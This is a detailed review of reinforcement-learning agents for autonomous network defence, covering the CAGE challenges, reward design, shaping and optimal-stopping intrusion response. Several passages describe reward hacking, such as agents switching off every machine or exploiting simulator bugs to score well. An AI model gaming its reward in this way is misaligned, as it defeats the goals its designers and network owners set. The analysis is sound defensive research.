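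These simulators also divide time into turns, which real networks do not have. In both CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan, the attacker normally moves before the defender in each step. Bates and colleagues show that an attacker can take a node and lose it within one step without affecting the observation or the reward. On a real network, the attacker might have copied a password in that time.

### Why the number of actions explodes

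In an example from CSET, a network of ten computers, each with ten programs that have ten security settings, gives an agent a thousand possible actions, about three times the maximum number of moves available on a turn in Go. Every new kind of object multiplies the total.

If the agent acts on one host at a time, the number of possible actions grows linearly with the number of hosts. With CAGE 2's commands, a network of 1,000 hosts would have 11,002 actions, compared with 145 for 13 hosts. In 2.5 million training steps, spread evenly across the actions, an agent would try each of 145 actions about 17,000 times but each of 11,002 actions only about 227 times, and it would face a much greater variety of situations. If the agent can act on every host at once, the number of possible actions grows exponentially. Five choices per host (analyse, decoy, remove, restore or nothing) give 5¹³, or about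 1.2 billion, combinations for 13 hosts.

The simplest remedy is to remove useless actions. A decoy works only on a host with a suitable operating system and a free port, and Emerson and colleagues list 37 workable pairings out of 104 possible ones. The winner of CAGE 2 considered only 36 actions in total and placed decoys according to a fixed plan. This works well on a known network, but Nyberg and Johnson object that someone would have to rewrite the rules by hand whenever the network changed.

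Another remedy is to split the decision. A policy can first choose a host and then a command for it, so that with 13 hosts and 11 commands it scores 24 options instead of 143. A hierarchy divides the decision among several policies. In Doppalapudi and colleagues' two-level defender, a planner picks a subnet, and an executor then needs to consider only the actions in that subnet.

Hierarchies in the CAGE Challenges were mostly designed to handle different attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the winner of the first challenge trained one PPO policy against B-line and another against Meander, plus a third policy to choose between them. Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchical agents were the strongest group in CAGE 2 as well. Training a separate policy for each attacker makes each policy's task easier but does not reduce the number of actions, and it depends on knowing the possible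 attackers in advance. Nyberg and Johnson kept B-line out of training because they thought a defender should not assume that knowledge.

### Several agents on one network

Large networks can also have several defence agents, each responsible for one part. Five agents with 30 actions each have about 24 million (30⁵) joint actions, but each agent chooses only from its own 30. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) presents this as an answer to the poor scaling of single agents, but warns that such teams are costly to develop.

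Part of the difficulty is that the agents learn at the same time. If each treats the others as part of the environment, that environment changes whenever another agent updates its policy, so an action that used to work may stop working. Exploration adds to the problem because an agent may get a bad reward for a good decision when another agent acts randomly. If each agent takes a random action 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so in a given step is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n agents. That is about 23% for five agents and 60% for 18, the number of drones in the third CAGE Challenge.

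Palmer and colleagues describe a compromise called centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use information from the whole team, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. This suits networks with slow or unreliable links between zones, although the agents may not find the best joint strategy.

### Policies for networks of any size

An ordinary policy network works only for the number of hosts it was trained on, and each of its inputs describes a particular host. Even replacing one host can therefore cause errors, because the four input bits that described the old host now describe a machine with a different role.

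Graph-based policies apply the same small neural network to every host. In Nyberg and Johnson's version, the policy starts with each host's own bits and combines them with information from the host's neighbours. It does this three times, so each host's description reflects machines up to three connections away. The policy then scores every host, picks one and chooses a command for it. These steps don't require a fixed number of hosts.

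Nyberg and Johnson trained these policies on a CAGE 2 variant with 13 hosts and tested them on seven variants with 10 to 16 hosts. The original network counts as 16, apparently because the graph includes routers. For comparison, they trained a separate ordinary neural network for each size. The total scores below are averages over all seven sizes, and a perfect score is 0.

| Policy | Average total score | Episodes without any penalty |
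|---|---|---|
| Untrained ordinary networks | −2,104 | 0% |
| Graph policy, three rounds | −113 | 18% |
| Graph policy, four rounds | −150 | 31% |
| Ordinary networks, one trained per size | −78 | 39% |

The graph policies clearly learned something that carries over to other network sizes, but the specialists were better on average. Training one graph policy also took about 40 minutes, while training seven ordinary neural networks took 28 minutes in total, at four minutes each. However, a graph policy can keep working when a host unexpectedly joins the computer network, unlike an ordinary neural network.

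Symes Thompson and colleagues used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which treats the nodes as a list of any length. They trained policies in Yawning Titan on random networks of 10, 20 or 40 nodes and tested each on 1,000 random networks of every size. Their score is the share of uncompromised nodes, summed over 100 steps. Converting it to the average number of compromised nodes makes the differences easier to see:

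| Nodes in training | Tested on 10 nodes | Tested on 20 nodes | Tested on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Most policies did about as well on an unfamiliar network size as the policy trained for that size. On 40 nodes, the 20-node policy left almost twice as many nodes under the attacker's control, though its score was just two points out of 100 lower and Symes Thompson and colleagues describe the result as only slightly worse. In at least one episode on a 10-node network, the 40-node policy had an average of 84% of the nodes compromised, compared with 8% and 9% in the other two policies' worst episodes. Such a failure would matter to a defender even if it happened once in a thousand episodes.

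Both experiments simplified the task. All nodes in the Yawning Titan tests were of one type, and the defender could see which ones the attacker held. Nyberg and Johnson left out decoys and did not let the agent act on the attacker's starting machine, because a graph policy could not distinguish individual hosts. An ordinary neural network learns from a host's position in the input that the host runs Windows, for example, or that a certain decoy will fit. A graph policy instead needs an explicit description of each host, and somebody has to decide what to include in it.

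## The reward, and how it can mislead the agent

The designer of a defence agent has to express everything the network's owner wants as one number per step. For CAGE 2, Kiely and colleagues used this formula:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10d

- h is the number of ordinary hosts under the attacker's full control. Subtracting 1 leaves out the attacker's starting machine.
- s is the number of servers under the attacker's full control.
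- r is 1 if the agent restores a host in this step, and 0 otherwise.
- d is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server in this step, and 0 otherwise.

The formula sets the relative weights of security and availability. Restoring a host carries the same penalty as leaving a server under the attacker's control for one step, or a user machine for ten. One disruption carries the same penalty as ten restorations. The agent learns to act on these weights, whether or not the network's owner would agree with them.

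Yawning Titan's rewards and penalties are quite different. The agent loses 10 points for isolating a node and 1 for restoring one, and gains half a point for doing nothing. It also loses a point for each compromised node, but only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. Under these rules alone, an agent that did nothing while an attacker held 15 of 50 nodes would gain half a point per step. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them.

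In CAGE 4, the agents lose points when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker carries out sabotage. The simulator also deducts a point for every Restore order, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss. It also accounted for 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from H-MARL Expert, so most of the gap between the two best-known defenders comes from how often they order a Restore.

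### High rewards for bad defences

CSET gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system. If the reward is −1 per infected machine, the agent can get a perfect score of 0 by switching all the machines off. McFadden and colleagues describe a similar policy that locks every account. A reward for blocking intruders could produce this policy if lockouts carried no penalty. Both examples are hypothetical, and a designer would probably notice either problem quickly. A penalty for lost service or a rule against mass shutdowns removes the extreme solution, but a badly chosen penalty can still make the agent isolate too many hosts or too few.

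*Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) uses a simpler reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its definition of a win includes quality of service. With one exception, an agent that stops an attack only by isolating the compromised hosts does not win.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to earn reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with bugs or missing constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. Switching off every machine exploits a flawed reward, so the designer has to change the reward. The unpenalised break-ins that Emerson and colleagues found in the original CAGE 2 simulator resulted from a bug, so the remedy was to repair the simulator.

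Other mistakes in the reward are harder to catch because the resulting policy looks reasonable. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write rewards for an agent that places decoys in Cyberwheel. The baseline reward, based on expert advice, subtracted 20 points per decoy. When the researchers asked for a more "proactive" defender, the model wrote a reward that added 20 points per decoy and penalised doing nothing. The agent placed many more decoys, but protection got worse. With the baseline reward, the attacker needed more than 15 steps to do its first damage in 95% of episodes. With the proactive reward, that threshold fell to 11 steps.

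A milder version, which deducted 5 points per decoy, beat the baseline against attackers labelled "stealthy" and "aggressive". However, the scripted attacker behaved the same way throughout, and only the rewards attached to its actions changed. The results therefore do not support Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that a defender should switch policies to suit the attacker. Each figure also depends on the worst two or three of 50 episodes.

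### Five rewards compared

A dense reward gives the agent feedback at nearly every step, while a sparse one does so only in a few situations. The terms are relative. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks called the CAGE 2 reward sparse in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), but they now call it dense. Their 2023 study found that training was sensitive to the absolute and relative sizes of the penalties. They now consider the study's results inconclusive, partly because they had judged the agents only by total reward.

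Their 2026 study compares five rewards:

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no nodes | +1 if no nodes are compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every node | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
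| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 formula |

The complex dense reward represents usual practice, although Bates and colleagues simplified Yawning Titan's version. They arranged the Yawning Titan nodes in a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. The attacker always entered at the same node and attacked in 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed. The agent could scan the network, restore a node or, in the main experiments, place a decoy. For each combination of reward, network size and order of moves, they trained 25 policies with PPO and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

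Total reward cannot show which agent defends best when each agent has a different reward. Bates and colleagues therefore defined a ground-truth score for each step t:

Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end)

Here m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step, after one side has moved, and m_end is the number at the end. If the attacker takes a third node and the agent immediately clears it, m_end is 2 but the score is 3. A lower score is better, and 0 means the attacker never held a node. Calculating the score requires the true state of the network, so it can be done in a simulator but not on a live network.

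They also measured risk as the average score over the worst 5% of episodes (50 out of 1,000). This measure, conditional value at risk, comes from finance and is useful here because a defender with a good average score may still occasionally fail disastrously. The table shows the average number of compromised nodes for PPO agents.

| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
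|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The advantage of the sparse positive-negative reward in Yawning Titan is large, and most of it comes from the bigger networks. With 50 nodes, its agents allowed 6.58 compromised nodes on average, compared with 16.06 under the complex dense reward. With two nodes, the complex dense reward was slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.92. (For five nodes the paper prints 8.73 under the complex dense reward, which is impossible on a five-node network. The overall average of 6.21 implies a figure of about 1.65.)

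The difference in MiniCAGE is much smaller. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.24 to 1.34 for the sparse positive reward and 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard one, so they overlap slightly.

The sparse positive reward works partly because every episode begins with a clean network, so even an agent acting at random collects a few points before the first break-in and can then learn to keep earning them. With the sparse negative reward, the penalty appears less often as the agent improves, so the agent has less to learn from. Subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward at every step gave much the same results on ten nodes, so the sign of the reward does not explain the difference.

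Some dense-reward results reflect a training problem rather than a badly specified goal. The dense negative reward only counts compromised nodes, so its best policy should also have an excellent ground-truth score. Its average of 6.29 shows that PPO usually failed to find that policy. Training with the complex dense reward can fail in the same way, but that reward's action penalties may also change which policy is best.

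### When the attacker's timing is unpredictable

Besides the usual attacker-first order, Bates and colleagues tried letting the defender move first and mixing the two orders, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. These are the average scores on 50 nodes:

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |
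| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| Dense negative | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Complex dense negative | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is also the lowest, 0.90, because the attacker takes a node in 90% of steps before the agent can respond. All 25 policies trained with each of the two best sparse rewards reached this score, but none of the dense-reward policies did. When the order of moves was random, performance fell sharply for every reward. The best policy under each of those two sparse rewards still scored 0.94, compared with about 27 for the best dense-reward policy, so training with the sparse rewards could produce good policies but did not do so reliably.

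The choice of algorithm also mattered. With DQN, the sparse positive agents averaged 1.42 across all network sizes when the order of moves was random, better than their 2.12 when the defender moved first. Sparse rewards still led overall, at 1.12 for sparse positive-negative against 5.44 for complex dense negative.

### What the sparse-reward agents gave up

The ground-truth score gives every node the same weight and does not account for lost availability, which makes some of the sparse-reward agents look better than they are. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the two best sparse rewards produced policies that restored a node in every one of the 100 steps, compared with 81 steps for the complex dense policies. On a real network, constant restoration might be worse for users than a minor intrusion, even if it earned a perfect score.

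Bates and colleagues say that sparse rewards can lead to sparing use of costly actions even without a penalty for them. Their MiniCAGE results support this only in comparison with the standard reward, as these averages per 100-step episode show:

| Event | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorations by the agent | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |
| Attacker gains full control of a user host | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
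| Attacker gains full control of an enterprise host | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Attacker gains full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

The standard reward gives an agent little reason to clean user machines unless it has learned that the attacker will use them to move further into the network. Restoring one loses the agent a point and prevents a loss of only a tenth of a point per step. Agents trained with this reward spent 57 steps per episode restoring enterprise hosts and only 16 restoring user machines, so the attacker kept coming back. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward mostly confined the attacker to the user subnet, which a security team would normally want.

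But the sparse positive agents let the attacker disrupt the critical server about nine times as often, and their worst 5% of episodes were also worse. For a factory that depends on that server, the standard agents may be the better choice despite allowing more break-ins. Adding an explicit penalty for disruption did not help, as the sparse positive-negative agents allowed 2.56 disruptions per episode. Bates and colleagues think more tuning might solve the problem. Another explanation they give is that the surest way to protect the server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck there, which they consider unacceptable on a real network.

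The MiniCAGE comparison also has a weak baseline. Under the CAGE 2 scoring formula, agents trained with the standard reward lost about 99 points per episode, mostly through their own restorations. Kiely and colleagues report that thirteen of the entrants in the original contest lost only 11 to 31 points against the same attacker over 100 steps. The simulators differ slightly, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Bates and colleagues used default training settings, so their study does not show that an agent trained with a sparse reward would beat a well-tuned agent trained with the standard one.

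Bates and colleagues also link the success of sparse rewards to episodes that begin with a clean, or nearly clean, network. Real intruders may have been inside for months before anyone installs an agent. If training started from such a network, the sparse positive reward would be 0 whether the attacker held one node or forty-nine, and the agent would learn nothing until it cleared the last one. Hicks and colleagues also recommend sparse rewards for tasks that start uncompromised, but Bates is a co-author, so this is not independent support. Their advice to record which hosts the attacker reaches and where the agent acts during testing applies to any reward, because total reward only shows how well the agent optimised the designer's formula.

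### Adding hints without changing the goal

Designers often add small bonuses for progress to help an agent that seldom receives a reward. This is called reward shaping, and a poorly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. If the agent earns a point for cleaning a host and loses none when the host is compromised, it can gain points by letting the attacker back in and cleaning the host again.

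Bates and colleagues point to a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how favourable the state is, and adds this bonus to the ordinary reward whenever the network moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is minus the number of compromised hosts, and γ is 0.99. Reducing two compromised hosts to one earns the agent 0.99 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.01. If the attacker then retakes the host, the agent receives 0.99 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.98. With the second step discounted, the total is 0.0398, so the cycle earns the agent the same reward as if two hosts had stayed compromised throughout.

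Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving a total bonus of γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). The agent cannot change the first state, and the designer can set the final potential to zero. Every policy starting from the same state then receives the same total bonus, so the best policy is unchanged, but the agent gets feedback earlier. If the final potential is not set to zero, it could change which policy is best, even in a 100-step episode. With γ = 0.99, it would still count at 37% of its value, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

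Bates and colleagues leave open whether anyone can construct a suitable potential for network defence, where the agent cannot see the true state. A simulator could calculate one during training, since it knows which hosts the attacker holds. But if an intrusion raised no alert, the agent would receive −0.98 in one step and about 0.01 in another that looked identical, which would make the hint noisy. On a live network, the designer would have to estimate the potential from alerts, and a false alarm would look like a lost host. A good potential should also reflect how much each host helps the attacker reach the critical server, and working that out is a large part of the original problem.

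*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) applies a related idea to CAGE 4, where all the agents normally share one reward for the whole network. Each agent is instead rewarded for the change in its own segment's health since the previous step, which makes it easier to link its actions to their results. Health depends on the attacker's presence and the reliability of services, with double weight for hosts that run industrial equipment. However, the new reward replaces the original instead of adding to it, so the 1999 guarantee does not apply. An agent rewarded only for its own segment also has little incentive to stop an attack from spreading to the next.

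## Deciding when and how to respond to an intrusion

An intruder needs time to get from a first foothold to anything valuable, so a defence agent has to decide when to respond as well as how. Responding too early disrupts innocent users, but waiting too long can let the intruder take over the host. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have modelled this timing decision mathematically. Under their assumptions, the best policy is to act once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold.

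### Turning alerts into a probability

Suppose an intrusion is under way in 1% of periods, and the monitoring software raises an alert in 60% of those periods and in 3.3% of periods without one. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain an intrusion, and 60 of these produce an alert. The other 9,900 produce about 327 false alarms. Since 60 of the about 387 alerts are genuine, the probability of an intrusion after a single alert is about 16%.

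Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any starting probability p:

new p = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.033(1 − p))

The agent can use the formula again after the next alert, starting from 16% instead of 1%. If the two alerts are independent, the probability rises to about 77%. If the next period passes without an alert, the probability falls from 16% to about 7%, because only 40% of periods with an intrusion produce no alert, compared with almost 97% of periods without an intrusion. This running estimate is called the agent's belief.

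Now suppose the agent receives a penalty of 4 for isolating the host and 10 for losing it to the attacker. Isolation is better when 10p is greater than 4, so when p is above 40%. After one alert, the expected penalty for leaving the host connected is about 1.6, so the agent waits. After two alerts it is 7.7, so the agent isolates the host.

The right response depends heavily on the starting probability and on whether the alerts are independent. If intrusions are under way in only 0.1% of periods, two alerts raise the probability to 25%, and the agent should keep waiting. If an administrator's scan sets off two sensors at once, the second alert may add no information, leaving the probability at 16%, as it was after the first. An agent that treated the alerts as independent would then isolate a host that is probably healthy.

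### Optimal stopping

The 40% rule compares isolating the host now with never isolating it, but a real defender can also wait for the next period's alerts before deciding. Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with choosing when to act, such as when to sell an asset or replace a machine. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) applies it to a defender with a single action, blocking the network's gateway. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) allows several actions.

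The model runs in 30-second steps. An intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step, so on average it begins after about 50 minutes. The defender sees how many severe alerts, lesser warnings and login attempts occurred in the latest step, and either continues or "stops". Each stop triggers the next defensive action on a fixed list. The first revokes all user certificates, which locks the attacker out of stolen accounts. The second blocks addresses that the detection software has flagged, and the third blocks all incoming traffic, including traffic from customers.

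With only one stop available, the rewards per step are:

| Choice | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +1 | −9 |
| Stop | 0 | +12.5 |

The final stop ends the episode, so a defender who uses it too early also gives up all later rewards.

With these rewards, the best policy is to stop whenever the probability of an intrusion, p, is at least some threshold α. The expected reward for stopping is 12.5p, and any fixed plan for responding to future alerts also has an expected reward that is a straight line in p. The best achievable reward at each p is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve, one that bends upwards. Stopping is best wherever this curve coincides with the line for stopping. Because the curve is convex and never falls below that line, the two can coincide only over a single unbroken range of p. That range includes p = 1, because waiting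 only adds penalties when an intrusion is certain, so it runs from α up to 1.

The value of α depends on the rewards and on how informative the alerts are. A defender who looked only at the next step would stop when 12.5p exceeded 1 − 10p, which happens when p is above about 4.4%. The real threshold is higher because stopping early gives up future rewards.

When the defender has several stops, each has its own threshold, and Hammar and Stadler prove that these thresholds never fall as the defender uses up its actions. The defender should therefore revoke certificates on weaker evidence than it needs for closing the gateway. The proof assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion. They found this assumption reasonable for their measurements, but it would fail if an attacker switched off the sensors.

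The researchers tested the idea on a replica of a company network with 31 components, using real attack tools. They first recorded 21,000 steps, about a week of activity, to learn how many alerts to expect with and without an intrusion. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the thresholds over 10,000 simulated episodes. In each round, it moved every threshold slightly up or down at random, ran one episode with those changes and another with the opposite changes, and shifted the thresholds towards whichever set of changes did better.

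The learned policies stopped nearly every intrusion and seldom acted before one had begun. They did far better than a rule that acted on any alert, and than Snort, a common intrusion-detection program, set to block traffic by its own rules. Acting on any alert is a very weak standard, though. PPO is a more useful comparison, and without any knowledge of thresholds it learned to defend about as well in under an hour of training. The threshold method learned to do this faster and gives the operator at most three numbers to inspect, but it doesn't seem to defend better.

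The policies also performed worse against attackers who avoided noisy scans. These attackers produced alert counts that mostly overlapped with those of normal traffic, so the agent was more likely to act too soon. Each attacker followed a fixed script, and Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each. The agent learned only when to act, because the researchers had chosen the order of the actions.

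### Water tanks and packet counts

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) let the agent choose its target as well. OT stands for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control industrial processes. Their network has three supervisory hosts (two operator consoles and an engineering workstation) and two controllers that each run a water tank. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks. It must first find a supervisory host, scan it, break in, and study how it controls the tanks.

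Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts: one for all traffic between subnets, one for each supervisory host and one for each controller. It then picks one of seven actions. It can do nothing, reset one of the three hosts, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset restarts the machine and changes its password and network address, which shuts the attacker out but can interrupt production.

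The agent tries to minimise a total penalty. In each period, a host adds 0.2 if the attacker has scanned it, 1.5 after a break-in and 3.5 once the attacker has learned to control the tanks from it. A tampered tank adds 10. Resetting a host adds 2 and resetting a tank process adds 3, so resetting everything adds 12.

Le and Stadler ran attacks on a replica of the network for 14 days and recorded 40,000 periods. Recording enough data for a full model of the traffic would have taken roughly a century, at about 2,000 measurements for each of the 52,500 combinations of network state and defensive action. So they assumed that the packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at that moment. In this model, a compromised host that the attacker is leaving alone produces the same traffic as a clean one.

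The network has 7,500 possible states, too many for the agent to recalculate the exact probability of each one at every step. The best agent, BF-PPO, therefore uses a particle filter, which keeps 500 guesses about the hidden state. The filter updates each guess using a model of the attacker and the network, then favours the guesses that fit the new packet counts. If the attacker has broken into the workstation in 400 of the 500 guesses, the agent puts the probability of a break-in there at 80%. A policy trained with PPO uses these probabilities to choose the action.

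Two other agents received raw packet counts instead, one from the latest period and the other from the latest four. BF-PPO had lower costs than both against all three scripted attackers, one of which avoided machines that the defender had recently reset. It did almost as well as an agent that could see the true state of the network. The agent with four periods of counts tended to do worse than the agent with one, so giving a policy more history does not replace a good estimate of the hidden state.

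Le and Stadler plot the costs without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge what "close" means here. Their training curves also use a logarithmic scale, on which a gap of 0.5 means a cost about 65% higher. They tested each agent on the replica in 20 episodes against each attacker, and BF-PPO performed worse there than in the simulator.

BF-PPO also beat a threshold rule that used beliefs but no learning. The rule multiplies the probability of each stage of attack by its cost for one period, and resets the host if the total exceeds a limit based on the cost of a reset. If that limit is the reset cost of 2, the rule would never reset a host that had been broken into until the attack reached its last stage, because earlier break-ins cost only 1.5 per period, even though leaving the host alone for two periods costs more than resetting it. A rule that looked further ahead might have closed much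 of the gap with BF-PPO.

The most serious limitation is that the particle filter needs a model of how the attacker behaves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, a report for the news site Help Net Security, calls this the "catch". If an intruder behaves differently from the model, the 500 guesses could all become wrong, and the agent might reset the wrong machine with high confidence. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or types of attack, and left operational safety for later work. The same idea could have a more modest use that needs no reinforcement learning. Pogorelec suggests a screen that shows human operators the probability that an attacker has broken into each host.

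### Who won the CAGE Challenges

The KTH experiments compare a few methods on networks the researchers built themselves, while the CAGE Challenges compare entries from many teams. Pure learning did less well in the CAGE Challenges than the number of papers about it might suggest.

Team Mindrake won the first challenge, which ended in February 2022, against three other entries. Its hierarchical agent, with one policy for each attacker and a controller to choose between them, lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against B-line and 4.58 against Meander. Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, also tested the parts separately:

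| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained against B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Policy trained against Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between them | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Correct policy every time | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Random choice between them | −41.68 | −33.52 |

Each policy performed badly against the attacker it had not been trained against. The controller removed almost all of that weakness by identifying the attacker, but there were only two possible attackers and it had been trained against both.

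A team from Cardiff University won the second challenge, held from April to July 2022, with a similar design, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field. Kiely and colleagues list the entries without team names, but the top agent in their list, a hierarchical PPO agent with some hand-written rules, is almost certainly Cardiff's. The table gives the midpoints of their confidence intervals, and the total covers episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps against both attackers.

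| Rank and method | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hierarchical PPO with rules | −13.8 | −16.6 | −54.6 |
| 2. Ensemble of PPO ensembles | −11.4 | −19.4 | −56.9 |
| 3. Hierarchical PPO | −12.8 | −17.7 | −57.1 |
| 8. Single PPO policy | −19.6 | −18.7 | −70.1 |
| 14. Hierarchical PPO | −17.4 | −57.7 | −119.7 |
| 17. Ensemble of Q-learning networks | −24.0 | −67.9 | −145.7 |

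In an ensemble, several policies vote on each action. The winner led by only 2.3 points, and the runner-up did better against B-line in the longer episodes. The contest also used the original simulator, which had bugs that Emerson and colleagues later found, so the order of the top few entries means little. The type of agent did not guarantee a good score either, since a hierarchical entry finished fourteenth.

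The leading agents also defended the network in different ways. The winner mostly inspected hosts and removed the attacker before it could gain full control. The next two relied on decoys, which take the defender one step to set up and usually use up at least two of the attacker's. The winner used more decoys in short episodes and more inspection and removal in long ones. The agents appear to have found at least two good ways to respond, with nearly equal scores.

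The second challenge provides little evidence about defenders that don't learn, and neither example below is a fair test of a well-designed playbook. Kiely and colleagues received one entry without a neural network, which used tree search to simulate possible futures before each move. It scored lowest, but it was so slow that the organisers could test it on only two episodes for each combination of attacker and length. *Beyond CAGE* describes a baseline rule that could only restore hosts, and a basic PPO agent beat it easily.

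Hand-written rules won the third challenge, in which drones with malware hidden in their firmware had to relay messages. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule-based protocol called Canary, which ranked first among 12 approaches from eight teams in the preliminary results of July 2023. Hicks and colleagues also tried standard learning methods, but the results were unsatisfactory. Bates and colleagues likewise report that the best entries used rules, and they knew of no effective learning agent for the task at the time.

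One reason for this may be that each drone saw only a small part of what was happening. The malware could intercept messages without setting off an alert, and a drone that retook control of another had a 15% chance of causing a false alarm. Hicks and colleagues improved their learning agents by adding the missing information to the observation, revising the reward and using the expert rules to guide training. A combination of rules and learned policies then beat all earlier results, including Canary's.

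The fourth challenge ended in May 2024. KEEP scored −193.68 on the final leaderboard, and H-MARL Expert later reached −129.53. By comparison, a placeholder agent in TTCP's instructions averages −18,386 in a sample run. Only 4.65 points separated the leaderboard's first two entries. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP repeatedly on the same 100 episodes, chance alone produced differences of up to 14.9 points, so the contest did not establish which of the top two was better. H-MARL's lead over KEEP, which came mostly from issuing fewer Restore orders, is too large to be due to chance.

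King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call their policy the best "non-heuristic" one for CAGE 4, which suggests that an entry with hand-written rules did well in this contest too and scored higher than theirs.

Researchers have found it hard to match the leading CAGE 4 entries with standard methods. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues compared four ways of training a team of agents. The two based on PPO did best but fell short of the top entries. Adding memory to the policies made them slightly worse, much as the longer packet history had done in the water-tank study. Messages between agents brought no lasting benefit, and rewarding each agent for its own part of the network made training worse. The learned policies often kept analysing a host after the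 attacker had taken full control of it, when they should have restored it. Rigoni and colleagues concluded that such policies were not ready for real networks.

An experiment by Rice and colleagues gives some idea of how much defenders could gain from better information. They added a helper that could see the true state of the network and order a Restore wherever the attacker was present, at most once every 32 steps for each agent. Against the standard attacker, the helper improved KEEP's score by only 12.5 points and made no measurable difference to H-MARL's. Against the more destructive attacker they had designed, it recovered 67% of KEEP's extra losses and 59% of H-MARL's. A good score against the standard CAGE 4 attacker is therefore weak evidence that a defender is good at finding intruders, an ability that matters a great deal when the intruder is destructive.

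## Changing the network's configuration as a defence

Some defences work without the defender first finding the intruder. For example, changing the addresses of a network's machines makes an attacker's list of targets useless. Researchers have proposed defence agents that alter the network by cutting off hosts, moving services, changing addresses or adding fake machines. Many of these proposals rely on a software-defined network, in which one central program, the controller, sets the forwarding rules for every switch.

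### One program in charge of every switch

In a conventional network, each switch has its own control unit, which makes reconfiguration slow. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes software-defined networking as an alternative with three layers. Applications send their requirements to a controller, which turns them into low-level rules that the switches follow when forwarding packets. A defence agent can be one of the applications.

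The controller monitors the whole network, including which links are working. When a packet matches none of a switch's rules, the switch reports it to the controller, which works out a path and installs rules along it. The controller can therefore detect unfamiliar connections, but it does not monitor activity inside the hosts. It may be unable to distinguish an attacker who takes over a server through a permitted connection from an ordinary user.

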